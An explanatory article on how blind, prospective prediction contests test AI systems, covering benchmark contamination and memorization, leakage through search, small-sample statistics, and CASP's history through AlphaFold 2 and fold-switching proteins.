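# Blind Prediction Contests as a Test of AI Research Agents

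## What makes a test blind and prospective

In a blind prediction contest, participants commit to their answers before they can see the correct ones. Organizers choose targets, such as proteins, theorems or experiments, collect predictions for each, and then score them against reference answers, which are the measured or proved results. The best-known contest is CASP, which has tested predictions of protein structure every two years since 1994. The program AlphaFold 2 had its breakthrough there in 2020. Researchers now run similar tests on research agents, which are AI systems that use tools to plan and carry out research steps over hours or days.

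In a blind test, the predictor cannot see the answer before committing to a prediction. In a prospective test, the predictions also come before anyone has published the answer or, in the strictest case, before anyone has it. If someone in 2026 takes a model whose training data end in 2024, cuts it off from the internet and asks it about an event in 2025, the test is retrospective, and it is blind only if the tester has closed every route to the answer. People who run contests take the difference seriously. In 2024, the assessors of one part of CASP16 (independent experts who score the entries and have none of their own) ran several programs on the targets for comparison. They made sure that the programs had not learned from data the participants lacked, but they still wrote in *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* that the outcomes "cannot be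 viewed as true CASP results".

### How recall raises a score

Language models learn from text that comes largely from the web, so if a test's questions and answers are online, some of them are probably in the training data. Contamination means that a test's answers, or close variants of them, are in a model's training data or in material it can look up. Memorization means producing an answer by recalling training data rather than by applying a rule that also works on new cases.

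A simple model shows what this does to a score. Let m be the share of answers that the system has memorized, and a its accuracy on new items. Then

observed score = m + (1 − m)a

A system that gets 30% of new items right (a = 0.30) and has memorized half the answers (m = 0.5) scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.65. But a score of 0.65 also fits a system that has memorized nothing and gets 65% of new items right, or one that has memorized 65% of the answers and gets no new items right. Without outside information about m, the score only puts an upper limit on a.

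The formula treats each answer as either memorized or not, but partial recall can do nearly as much damage. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows this for forecasts graded by the Brier score, an error measure equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). If leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the truth, the remaining error is (1 − w)² of the original. Moving the forecast halfway therefore removes 75% of the error, and moving it 30% of the way removes 51%.

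Zhang and Stadie show that comparing scores on items from before and after the training cutoff, the date after which developers added nothing to the training data, cannot establish whether memorization inflated the scores. Models legitimately have more information about the months around their cutoff, so their performance declines on later events even without memorization. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after the cutoff, which the models could not have memorized, and four still scored significantly higher on the older questions. Steady scores over time don't prove that a test is clean either. Estimating the inflation requires an outside reference, such as a comparable model known not to have memorized answers to the same questions.

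Chemistry offers a more direct sign of recall, because measurements are noisy. A competent chemist can roughly estimate a molecule's solubility from its structure, but cannot work out the third significant figure of the published value, which usually lies within the experimental error. Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) used this limit to audit 22 models on 12 datasets of molecular properties in *Molecular Déjà Vu*. They counted how often a prediction that matched the first figure, or the first two, also matched the next, and compared that rate with the best rate possible from knowing only how the dataset's values are distributed. The models' rate was significantly higher in 89 of the 264 combinations of model and dataset. On FreeSolv, a collection of energies for dissolving small molecules in water, one model had a median error of 0.020 kcal/mol, although most of the measurements have an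 assumed uncertainty of 0.6 kcal/mol.

The amount a model recalled varied with its reasoning setting. At the lowest setting, the count of 89 fell to 47, so an audit at a low setting can miss much of the recall. No model showed retrieval on the newest dataset, antiviral potencies from a 2024–2025 blind challenge. The dataset's date cannot fully explain this, since only three of the 22 models had a stated cutoff before its publication. Its molecules had also spread very little, and Busch and colleagues found them in none of the three indexes of training text they searched. They also tested four models on three datasets with the molecules disguised. The model that had previously led on all three datasets no longer led on any of them. The disguise also hid chemical information useful for predicting without recall, so lost recall explains only part of the rise in errors. But errors rose most for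 the two models that had retrieved most, which a harder task alone would not obviously cause.

### Grades of protection

The table lists ways test designers can guard against recall, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. A test may combine two of them.

| Where the answers are | What this rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | Nothing by itself | Recall from training; lookup during the test |
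| Privately held-out answers | Copying from the public web | Access by owners and funders; undetected errors |
| Items dated after the training cutoff | Recall of the answer, if the date is right | Wrong dates; lookup during the test |
| Unpublished answers | Recall and lookup, if nobody leaks | Hints and leaks from those who know |
| Answers nobody has yet | Any leak of the answer | Long waits; flawed scoring rules |

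SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, was for a time the standard public test of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three could reproduce the original human fix or details of the task text for at least some problems, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. An agent that searches the web can find answers to a public test even if it never trained on them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, found that a search agent could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a medical benchmark. They estimated that this inflated scores by up to 4% on the benchmarks they studied.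 That effect is modest, but an agent with more time to search might find more answers.

Keeping a test's answers private does not guard against people who already have them. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI built with funding from OpenAI. As Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains, OpenAI owned the 300 commissioned problems and had access to all the solutions except those to 50 held-out problems. This access is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers, but outsiders have to trust that it did not. Private answers are also harder for outsiders to correct. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

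A time split tests a model on items newer than its training cutoff, so the answers don't have to be secret. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a large test of this kind. It gives the model only evidence from before a fixed date, January 2025 for most models, and scores its predictions against outcomes from November 2025. The evidence sits in a sandbox without network access, so an agent can analyse the files but cannot search the web. The more than 30,000 items cover citations, conference awards, researchers' future topics and benchmark scores. The outcomes were already public when Ye and colleagues ran the models, so the test is retrospective, and its blindness depends on the sandbox and the cutoff dates.

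To test for memorization, they also asked about awards for papers from before the cutoff. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 47.2% on the older papers and 29.5% on the newer ones, as one would expect if it recalled the older awards. GPT-5.2, however, scored 3.5% on the older papers and 28.7% on the newer ones. The two sets of papers may differ in difficulty, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of memorization. No model scored above 34% on the newer papers, while random guessing among the four award tiers would give 25%.

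Cutoff dates are unreliable. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that developers publish them as guidance, not as a guarantee, and that data collected later for fine-tuning can carry newer information. The effective cutoff can also vary by source and topic, according to earlier work that *OracleProto* (2026) reviews. If the system may search the web, a date filter is a poor substitute for a sandbox. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested Google's filter on 393 forecasting questions in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. For 41% of the questions, the filter let through at least one page that revealed the answer, often because someone had updated an old page. On a subset of such questions, pages with strong leaks improved a model's Brier score from 0.242 to 0.108.

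A forecaster can also infer some answers just from knowing that the tester already has them, and no filter can stop this. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking, in 2025, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the tester already has the answer, it must be "no".

A test that uses unpublished answers does not depend on dates. The answers exist only in a laboratory's or an author's files, so a model cannot get them through training or search unless someone discloses them. CASP works this way, as do recent tests in which models predict the results of unpublished laboratory experiments. These tests still require trusting people not to share the answers, hint at them in the wording of the questions, or pick targets with a particular entrant in mind. Once the answers become public, the same targets no longer provide a blind test.

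An answer cannot leak if nobody has it yet. Paleka and colleagues describe asking about unresolved events and scoring the predictions later as the gold standard for forecasting. ForecastBench and FutureX continually test forecasting models this way. In mathematics, the Open Problems part of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* uses unsolved problems and programs that check proposed solutions. The drawback is that results may take years, and an open problem may never be solved.

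A blind contest also needs a sound scoring rule. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster that stakes all its predictions on one outcome of an election has an even chance of ranking first without being the best forecaster. Committing to predictions also means little unless the organizers limit how many each entrant may make. In *Adversarial Fast-Moving Real-World Domains as Test Beds For Benchmarking AI Scientist Capabilities*, the best model matched 10 of 40 real design innovations for the 2026 Formula 1 season, but it made 166 proposals across its runs.

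### Close relatives of the answer

Blinding hides the answer to a target, but a system can still score well by using answers to similar targets. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of overlap between training data and test items: exact copies, items with the same meaning, and items that only share a source or distribution. The usual filters look for matching text, so they can miss the last two.

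Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3. They found reworded equivalents for 76% of the problems in one programming benchmark and all of those in another. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents. They then trained models on equivalents of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and tested them on the other half. At a realistic rate of contamination, scores on the untouched half rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. In most of their experiments, such gains did not carry over to related benchmarks, although the comparison test for MuSR was so hard that the model scored near chance on it anyway.

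Test items dated after the training cutoff can still resemble the training data. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested four programs that predict how a small molecule sits in a protein. All 2,600 test cases came out after the programs' training cutoff, so none of the exact answers could have been in the training data. Accuracy still fell steadily as the cases became less like the training examples, and Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the programs largely memorize. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, however, reports that such programs put about 90% of molecules in the right part of the binding site, compared with 80% for an older docking method, and that they also worked on molecules unlike those in their training data. But all of those cases involve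 a single enzyme, and finding the right part of the site is a looser criterion than getting the exact position.

Relying on similar known cases is legitimate, since human experts often reason by analogy, but it limits what a score can show. To claim that a system can handle unfamiliar problems, the tester has to measure how much the targets differ from known cases. It also helps to have a baseline, which is the score of a simple or older method on the same targets. If copying the answer from the most similar known case does almost as well as the system, a high score is not very informative.

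### Reading small samples

Fresh targets are scarce, so blind tests are often small. A Wilson confidence interval shows how much a small count can tell. For a success rate p in n trials, its 95% limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Seven successes in 10 give a 95% Wilson interval of roughly 0.40 to 0.89, so over many similar targets the system might succeed less than half the time or nearly nine times in ten. Seventy successes in 100 give about 0.60 to 0.78. For a perfect 10 out of 10, Wilson's formula gives about 0.72 to 1, while the more familiar "plus or minus" formula gives an interval of zero width. The calculation assumes that the targets are independent, so the real uncertainty is larger if several are variations on one problem.

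### Proteins in brief

Cells build proteins as chains of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. The order of the amino acids is the protein's sequence, and biologists write it as a string of letters. Most chains fold into a compact three-dimensional structure, which largely determines what the protein can do. Secondary structure is the local pattern along the chain. Some stretches coil into helices, while others run as extended strands that lie side by side in sheets. Laboratories deposit the structures they measure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971. Researchers train prediction programs on these structures and test the programs against newly deposited ones.

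Proteins that descend from a common ancestor have related sequences and usually similar structures, so a program can often get close to the right structure by copying a relative's from the archive. Related sequences help even when nobody has measured any of their structures. Biologists line them up so that each column holds the same position in every protein. If two positions touch in the folded chain, a change at one often survives only with a compensating change at the other, such as a smaller amino acid that makes room for a larger one. Columns that vary together therefore suggest which parts of the chain are close together in the fold, and enough such pairs narrow down the fold of the whole protein.

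Related proteins also complicate the division into training and test sets, since a random split can put nearly identical proteins in both. A stricter method groups proteins by similarity and keeps each group in one set. *Learning Protein Structure-Function Relationships through Knowledge-guided Representation Decomposition* (2026) notes that scores typically fall when proteins are grouped by sequence, and fall further when they are grouped by structure. Another method splits proteins by their release date in the Protein Data Bank, a practice that AlphaFold popularized, according to *Machine learning for RNA-targeting drug design* (2025). This follows the order in which structures became available, but test proteins can still have older relatives in the training set. Whether that is a flaw depends on the intended use. For a biologist studying another member of a well-known family, a test without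 relatives would be harder than the real task.

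## CASP from 1994 to 2020 and the result of AlphaFold 2

At the start of the 1990s, new methods seemed to have brought protein structure prediction within reach. Some simplified the physics of the chain. Others, known as threading, tried a sequence on one known structure after another to find the best fit. But *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the methods did much less well in practical use. Some of the reported successes may have been "postdiction", meaning that the predictors already knew the structures. In 1994, John Moult of the University of Maryland and colleagues set up CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, to test the methods when their users did not know the structures.

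The organizers wrote of the first round that "plenty went wrong with these predictions", and they considered this the main value of the exercise. Predictors had a reliable guide only when a related protein had a known structure, and even then they struggled to build a model closer to the target than that structure. For proteins without such a relative, the predictions were essentially random. After the second round, in 1996, one assessor suggested that predictions were no longer certain to fail.

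### One round, step by step

The targets for a round come from laboratories that have solved a protein's structure, or expect to soon, but have not made it public. In the early rounds, the organizers asked individual laboratories around the world for targets, and each could usually offer only one. By the seventh round, in 2006, large projects that determine structures in bulk supplied nearly all the targets. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007) describes a three-week hold that the Protein Data Bank placed on structures from the largest contributors. Predictors could therefore work on proteins whose structures had already been solved, which reduced the number of failed targets. Laboratories can now nominate a target by ticking a box when they deposit a structure, according to CASP's *Questions and Answers*.

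The organizers post the target's amino acid sequence on the CASP website and send it to registered servers, which are programs that return predictions automatically. In CASP14, the 2020 round, servers had 72 hours to reply and human teams usually had three weeks. CASP7 gave servers 48 hours, and the 2026 round usually gives human teams two weeks. The extra time lets human teams run slower calculations and use their judgement. The server results show what a biologist can expect from a program alone. A longer deadline also gives the target's structure more time to leak, so the organizers of CASP7 tightened the deadlines for human teams.

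Human teams also receive the servers' models and, according to Moult and colleagues, usually start from them, so the entries are not independent attempts. For one CASP14 target, 11 groups submitted a model from tFold, a public server run by the Chinese company Tencent, as their own best answer. A few of them made small changes first.

Each group may submit up to five models of a target and marks one as its first choice. Without a marked first choice, a group could submit five different shapes and take credit for whichever turned out best. CASP issues an accession number for each accepted submission as a record that the group made the prediction.

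Independent assessors then compare the models with the laboratory structures. They know the entrants only by number, and CASP forbids entrants to contact them. A data centre at the University of California, Davis calculates standard scores, but the assessors interpret the scores, may add their own measures and sometimes rank models by eye. An assessor who knew the teams could therefore favour one through the choice of measure. In CASP7, the assessors learned the teams' names only after presenting their results to the organizers and to each other. Assessors later present the results at a public meeting and in a special issue of the journal *Proteins*, and CASP publishes all the models.

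If a structure becomes public too early, or the laboratory doesn't solve it in time, the organizers cancel the target. In CASP7 they released 104 sequences and received 102 structures. They cancelled four targets because of early release, and the assessors rejected three more because the laboratory structures were poor, which left 95. *Target classification in the 14th round of the critical assessment* (Kinch, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2021) reports that laboratories offered 84 targets for CASP14, of which 14 were dropped. Nine of these had no structure in time for the evaluation. Another had a template in the archive with an identical sequence, so predictors could have copied it. Cancelling unsolved targets is unavoidable, but it probably biases the sample towards proteins that are easier to measure.

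### Measuring a model with GDT_TS

CASP's main score since its third round is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". A program lays the predicted structure over the laboratory structure and checks how far each amino acid is from its true place, using one carbon atom, the alpha carbon, to mark its position. Distances are in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. If P1, P2, P4 and P8 are the percentages of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their true place, then

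GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

Suppose a protein has 100 amino acids, and a model places 60 of them within 1 Å of their experimentally determined positions, 80 within 2 Å, 90 within 4 Å and 98 within 8 Å. Its GDT_TS is (60 + 80 + 90 + 98) / 4 = 82. An amino acid within 1 Å counts towards all four percentages, while one 6 Å away counts only towards the 8 Å percentage.

The older measure, root-mean-square deviation, squares the distances before averaging them, so a few large errors can dominate it. Suppose a model places 90 of 100 amino acids perfectly but has a ten-amino-acid tail 30 Å out of place. If the model and the experimental structure are aligned on the correct part, the deviation is √(0.1 × 30²), or about 9.5 Å. A second model that misplaces every amino acid by 5 Å, in random directions, scores better, with a deviation of only 5 Å. GDT_TS gives the first model 90 and the second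 25, which is much closer to how a biologist would judge them.

A random model typically scores between 20 and 30. At around 50 the overall fold is usually right, and as scores rise above 80, more of the details are right too. Experts differ on where a prediction becomes as good as an experiment. Lupas and colleagues put the line at about 95. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), the organizers' overview of CASP14, puts it at about 90, because errors in the experiments make a perfect score very unlikely. The share of proteins on which a program is said to match experiment depends on which line is used.

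### Difficulty classes and z-scores

Many proteins consist of several domains, which are compact parts that can fold on their own. Assessors often score these separately, since a small error in the angle between two domains can spoil the score of a model that gets both of them right. CASP14 had 96 such scoring units in four classes of difficulty:

| Class | Relation to known structures | Units in CASP14 |
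|---|---|---|
| TBM-easy | A clear relative to use as a template | 27 |
| TBM-hard | A relative that is harder to use | 31 |
| FM/TBM | Only remote structural relatives | 15 |
| FM ("free modeling") | No relative detectable from the sequence | 23 |

Kinch and colleagues based the classes partly on how well the 20 best servers did on each target, so a target could be classed as hard partly because servers scored badly on it. A "free modeling" target can still have a known fold, because the protein may have a distant relative in the archive whose sequence has changed so much that no search finds it. Kinch and colleagues counted only 10 new folds among the 96 units.

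Raw scores rank groups poorly across targets of such different difficulty, since a score of 60 may be weak on one target and outstanding on another. CASP therefore converts each score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average for that target. If the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 15, a model with a GDT_TS of 80 has a z-score of 2.

*TS Analysis*, the official ranking table for CASP14, lists four steps for scoring groups. The organizers calculate z-scores for all the first-choice models of a target. They remove models with z-scores below −2, so that a few useless ones do not distort the average, and recalculate the scores for the rest. They raise any score below a chosen floor, either −2 or 0, to that floor. Finally, they add up each group's scores over all targets.

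The floor also sets the score for a missing entry. With a floor of −2, a group called FOLDYNE, which entered one of the 92 domains open to all groups and scored 0.73 on it, finished with 0.73 − 91 × 2 = −181.27, so nobody could reach the top by entering only favourable targets. With a floor of 0, a bad prediction scores the same as a skipped target, which encourages groups to try risky methods. Under either rule, z-scores only measure how far a group is from the other entrants. A mediocre method could in principle have a large lead in a weak field, so one has to read z-scores together with GDT_TS.

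### From the first round to CASP13

Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition* lists a best median GDT_TS of 47 in 1994 and about 60 in 2002. Most of that gain came from better search tools, which found increasingly distant related proteins to use as templates. Physics-based methods had some success with small proteins but did not scale to larger ones. Overall progress then largely stopped for more than a decade.

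Progress came from inferring contacts between positions that vary together across related sequences. CASP had tested contact prediction since 1996, but for years only about 20% of the most confident predictions for distant parts of the chain were correct. One obstacle was that if position A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also tend to vary together, even if they never touch. Statistical methods that considered all pairs at once could separate direct links from indirect ones, and by 2016 the best groups got 47% of these predictions right.

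At CASP13 in 2018, neural networks raised this to 70%. They treated the table of contacts much like an image and could estimate the distance between two positions, whereas earlier methods predicted only whether the two were in contact. On the hardest targets, the GDT_TS of the best models rose from around 40 to more than 60. DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, entered for the first time with a system called AlphaFold and had the most accurate results overall. But Lupas and colleagues describe its performance as "more incremental than transformational", since it produced the best model in only about a third of the cases.

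Because every round uses new proteins, scores can also rise if the targets are easier. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019) checked for this in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the overview of CASP13, and found that the free-modeling targets of 2016 and 2018 were almost equally similar to known structures. Easier targets therefore do not explain the jump. The archive also grew from about 2,800 structures at the time of the first CASP to almost 175,000 during CASP14, which gave every method more to copy and learn from. In CASP14, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington entered its server from the previous round with its method unchanged, and the assessors of the hardest targets used it as a baseline. With negative z-scores counted as 0, the old server's total was 10.8, and the same laboratory's best entry totaled 92.1.

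### AlphaFold 2 in CASP14

DeepMind built an entirely different system, AlphaFold 2, for CASP14. The first AlphaFold had predicted distances between amino acids and then searched for a structure to fit them. AlphaFold 2 uses one network to predict three-dimensional coordinates directly from the target's sequence, an alignment of related sequences and any templates it finds. It also estimates how accurate each part of its prediction is.

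AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS was 92.4. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), DeepMind's own account, reports that 87 of the 92 domains scored above 70 and 58 scored above 90, taking the best of five models for each. The independent assessors' figures in *Topology evaluation of models for difficult targets in the 14th round* (Kinch, Pei and colleagues, 2021) support this. On the 38 domains in the two hardest classes, AlphaFold 2's first-choice models had a mean score of 84.6, compared with DeepMind's figure of 88.0 for all 92 domains. Of the 38, 33 scored above 70 and 14 above 90.

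The table compares these results with the rest of the field, using the official ranking and the figures from Kinch and colleagues.

| Measure, for first-choice models | AlphaFold 2 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of z-scores, 92 domains | 244.0 | 90.8 (Baker, second place) |
| Average z-score, 92 domains | 2.65 | 0.99 (Baker) |
| Average z-score, 38 hardest domains | 2.51 | 1.02 (Baker) |
| Mean GDT_TS, 38 hardest domains | 84.6 | 66.5 (best model from any other group) |

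The last row overstates the other groups' performance because it combines their best model for each target, and nobody could have identified those models without the answers. AlphaFold 2 still scored 18 points more than this combination. Its sum of 244.0 is the same whether the floor is −2 or 0, so its first-choice model did not score below average on any of the 92 domains.

The ranking also depended little on the choice of score. Kinch and colleagues tried 25 scoring schemes, and the same seven groups came top in 20 of them. AlphaFold 2's lead was larger on measures that reward correct placement of side chains, the parts that differ from one amino acid to another. Other groups beat AlphaFold 2's first-choice model on only two of the 38 hardest domains. One of the two proteins was flexible, and the other was part of a large ring whose pieces take their shape from their neighbours.

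The other groups had also improved. The servers in CASP14 did about as well as the best models from all groups in CASP13, although DeepMind had released no code for its 2018 system and published the full details only many months after that year's meeting. Kryshtafovych and colleagues drew a trend line through the best models of CASP14, and it falls only from a GDT_TS of about 95 on the easiest targets to about 85 on the hardest. They concluded that the problem of computing structure from sequence was solved "at least for single, ordered, proteins".

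### Explanations that blinding excluded

The structures were not public, so AlphaFold 2 could not have learned them from its training data. A leak was still possible, and the assessors took that seriously. In August 2020, when the assessors knew the leading entrant only as group 427, one of them, Nick Grishin, told a meeting that the group was either "close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow".

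Lupas and his colleagues, who were also assessors, could test this with X-ray data they had held for almost ten years on a receptor from the membrane of a microbe. They had not been able to work out the receptor's structure. An X-ray experiment records how strongly a crystal scatters the rays in each direction but not the phases of the waves, and both are needed to calculate the structure. In a technique called molecular replacement, a sufficiently accurate model of the protein supplies approximate phases. The receptor became target T1100, and its structure could not have leaked because nobody knew it. The group solved the structure readily with AlphaFold 2's model, which later scored about 80 on the target. The next best model scored about 55.

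The structure of T1100 is not fully independent of the prediction that helped to solve it. But the X-ray data are much older than the prediction, and models from other groups made poor starting points for the same data even though their overall fold was good. Models from CASP14 also helped laboratories to solve two other difficult crystal structures and to derive an atomic structure from a blurrier electron microscope image. These cases are too few to give a success rate, but they show, without relying on a GDT_TS threshold, that the models were accurate enough for practical work, whereas the methods of the early 1990s had disappointed their users.

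Blinding also prevented DeepMind from tuning its system to the reference answers, but the team could still change the system during the contest. DeepMind entered the human track, with one researcher at a time running the system and checking its output. The team intervened substantially on three proteins. The largest protein was an enzyme of 2,180 amino acids from a virus that infects bacteria. CASP had cut it into pieces and released nine of them as separate targets, and AlphaFold 2 gave several of its predictions low confidence scores. The team found more related sequences by searching with the whole chain, predicted some pieces again and used them as templates for the full protein. This raised the average score on the nine pieces from 67.4 to 85.4. The team then retrained the network on longer stretches of protein, and the new version scored 86.5 without manual intervention.

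The predictions were still blind, since the team had only the program's own confidence estimates to guide it. But CASP14 scored a changing program together with the people who ran it. Across all domains, the interventions improved the first-choice models by an average of 1.14 points over the automatic system as it stood when each target came out, and by 0.01 over the version from the end of the round. Jumper and colleagues warn that trying too many changes and keeping those that raise the confidence estimate would eventually make that estimate less reliable.

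The rules also left little room for choosing results afterwards. AlphaFold 2 submitted models for all 92 domains, and its first choices averaged 88.0, while the best of its five models for each domain would have averaged 88.8. Chance does not plausibly explain so many good predictions. AlphaFold 2 succeeded on 87 of the 92 domains, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 0.88 to 0.98 for its success rate. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because several targets were pieces of that one viral enzyme and 44% of the entries came from viruses.

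The assessors scored only the coordinates, so they did not have to understand the method. DeepMind described its system at the conference in less detail than CASP expects, which caused some controversy, though it later published a full account and released code. Without those details, the blind test could still show that the system worked, but not why it worked.

An exercise during the pandemic shows how much CASP depends on having experimental structures to check models against. CASP groups modeled ten proteins from the COVID-19 virus whose structures nobody knew, and other programs estimated which models were most accurate. When laboratories later solved two of the structures, AlphaFold's models were by far the most accurate. Only one of the estimation programs had ranked an AlphaFold model first, and only for one target. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that programs that look for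 agreement among models failed because the best models were so unlike the rest. If CASP had judged models by agreement, it might have missed how accurate AlphaFold's were.

Reference answers can be wrong too. AlphaFold 2 did poorly on target T1029, whose reference structure came from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a technique that infers distances between atoms in solution. Other researchers later found that AlphaFold 2's model fitted the NMR data better than the reference did. They used the model to guide a new analysis of the data, and the revised structure agreed with the model at a GDT_TS of 89. This is weaker evidence than a blind score would be, because the revised structure was not independent of the model. For a second NMR target, T1027, *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* reports that AlphaFold 2's model fitted the data less well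 than the reference. The hardest targets in CASP14 also tended to have the least precise laboratory structures, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 95 to 85 was due to errors in AlphaFold 2's predictions.

### Resemblance to known structures

AlphaFold 2 trained on the archive and could also look up templates in it. Of the 38 hardest domains, 48% had distant relatives in the archive, and another 26% resembled known folds but showed no sign of common ancestry. AlphaFold 2 could therefore have scored well on these targets by recognizing a familiar fold despite an unfamiliar sequence.

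AlphaFold 2 could not have produced its results by copying the most similar known structure, which is the simplest version of this explanation. Kinch and colleagues tested this by comparing each model with the best template, which they chose using the solved structure. They used LGA_S, a similarity score from 0 to 100 that does not require the two proteins to have matching sequences. The best template rarely scored above 50. AlphaFold 2's model scored higher on all 38 domains, and on average its score was almost two and a half times as high. On one domain of 404 amino acids, the template scored 15.3 and the model 92.7.

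The 10 new folds are a stricter test, because the archive held no complete fold of the same kind. Four of them belonged to the large viral enzyme, and DeepMind's submitted models for these scored 94.9, 87.3, 83.8 and 71.7. So AlphaFold 2 could predict at least some folds it had not seen. However, Kinch and colleagues note that most of the new folds could be put together from arrangements already in the archive. For instance, one domain of five helices was new as a whole, but they found a close match for its second to fourth helices in one known protein and for its third to fifth in another. The result is therefore consistent with AlphaFold 2 having learned many local patterns and how they fit together.

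Kryshtafovych and colleagues go further and write that AlphaFold 2 "is clearly not just using pattern recognition". They argue that at this level of accuracy there are astronomically more possible arrangements of atoms than the archive contains, so the program must generalize. This is a good argument against the program recalling whole structures, but a weaker one against it recombining learned parts, since a modest number of parts can combine into an astronomical number of structures.

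One of their own observations suggests that the program learned patterns in the archive rather than physics in the usual sense. Three targets had sites that hold a zinc atom or a haem group, and AlphaFold 2 modelled these sites accurately even though its calculation did not include the zinc or haem. A simulation of the forces between atoms would normally need them to keep the site in shape. A program trained on many such sites from the archive, most of them presumably with the zinc or haem in place, could reproduce the shape without them.

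The contest was also too small to reveal every dependence on known proteins. Among the free-modeling targets of CASP12 and CASP13, accuracy fell when few related sequences were available. In CASP14, with 23 targets, this effect seemed to have disappeared. But when DeepMind tested AlphaFold 2 on a much larger set of structures, accuracy declined for alignments of fewer than about 30 sequences, although some predictions from a single sequence were still very good. This larger test was retrospective and run by the system's own developers, so it offers less protection against bias than CASP.

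It is also unclear how far the result extends to kinds of proteins not in the contest. CASP's targets are harder on average than a random new structure from the archive, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, so the contest results probably do not overstate the program's accuracy on ordinary proteins. But CASP usually has one laboratory structure for each target, and some proteins have more than one shape. Target T1024 is a transporter that opens alternately towards the inside and the outside of a cell. DeepMind's team knew this from related proteins and noticed that AlphaFold 2's five initial models were nearly identical. When the team supplied only templates of the other state, they had little effect on the program's predictions. The program produced the other state only after the team cut the alignment from 5,702 sequences to 30.

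The team submitted models of both states, since it could not tell from the sequence which one the laboratory had captured. The third model matched the laboratory's structure best, because a large molecule in the channel had forced the transporter open towards the outside. A paper cited by Jumper and colleagues compared the first model with distances measured by spectroscopy, and suggests that it was also correct, for the inward-facing state, whose structure no laboratory had determined. The problem hardly affected the main ranking, because the assessors had split the protein into its two halves for scoring and AlphaFold 2 predicted both well. Splitting works when rigid halves move against each other, but not when part of the chain refolds into a different structure.

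## Fold-switching proteins and the limits of a single correct answer

Some proteins, called fold-switching proteins, do refold in this way. They take two stable shapes with different secondary structure, depending on conditions. One of the best-studied is RfaH, which helps the bacterium *Escherichia coli* copy certain genes into RNA and make proteins from them. RfaH has two domains. When it is inactive, the second, called the C-terminal domain, is a bundle of helices packed against the first. When RfaH binds the enzyme that copies genes, at a DNA sequence called *ops*, the C-terminal domain comes loose and refolds into a sheet of strands. In that form it can bind the ribosome, which builds proteins. The change is reversible. The C-terminal domain stays helical only while it is in contact with the first domain, and otherwise folds into the sheet.

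Nobody knows how common fold-switching proteins are. In *Predicting multiple conformations via sequence clustering and AlphaFold2*, Wayment-Steele, Ojoawo and colleagues (2023) say that researchers have thoroughly characterized fewer than ten families. They also cite an analysis of the Protein Data Bank that put the share at 0.5% to 4% of all proteins. Lee and Porter (2026) suggest 4% to 5% in *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*. Another well-studied case is KaiB, part of the daily clock of cyanobacteria. About 40 of its 108 amino acids change their secondary structure when it switches.

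### What single-reference scoring leaves out

CASP14 was a blind test, and AlphaFold 2's score in it was valid. But most targets had only one reference structure, so a program could miss a protein's second fold without losing points.

Suppose 5 of 100 targets switch folds, and a program returns only one fold for each target but predicts the other 95 targets perfectly. The program loses nothing on a fold switcher if it returns the fold that the laboratory deposited. Even if it scores zero on all five, its average score falls only from 100 to 95. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because part of a fold switcher often keeps its shape. A model of KaiB with 68 amino acids exactly right and the other 40 far out of place would have a GDT_TS of about 63, and five errors of that size would lower the average by less than 2 points.

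This last case is the most likely. As Lee and Porter explain, experiments such as crystallography tend to capture a protein's most stable shape, while programs like AlphaFold mostly predict the shape that is most common in their training data. These will often be the same shape. A better program that predicted both folds would have no advantage. It could enter the second fold among its five models, as DeepMind did with the transporter T1024, but it would get credit only for the model closest to the reference.

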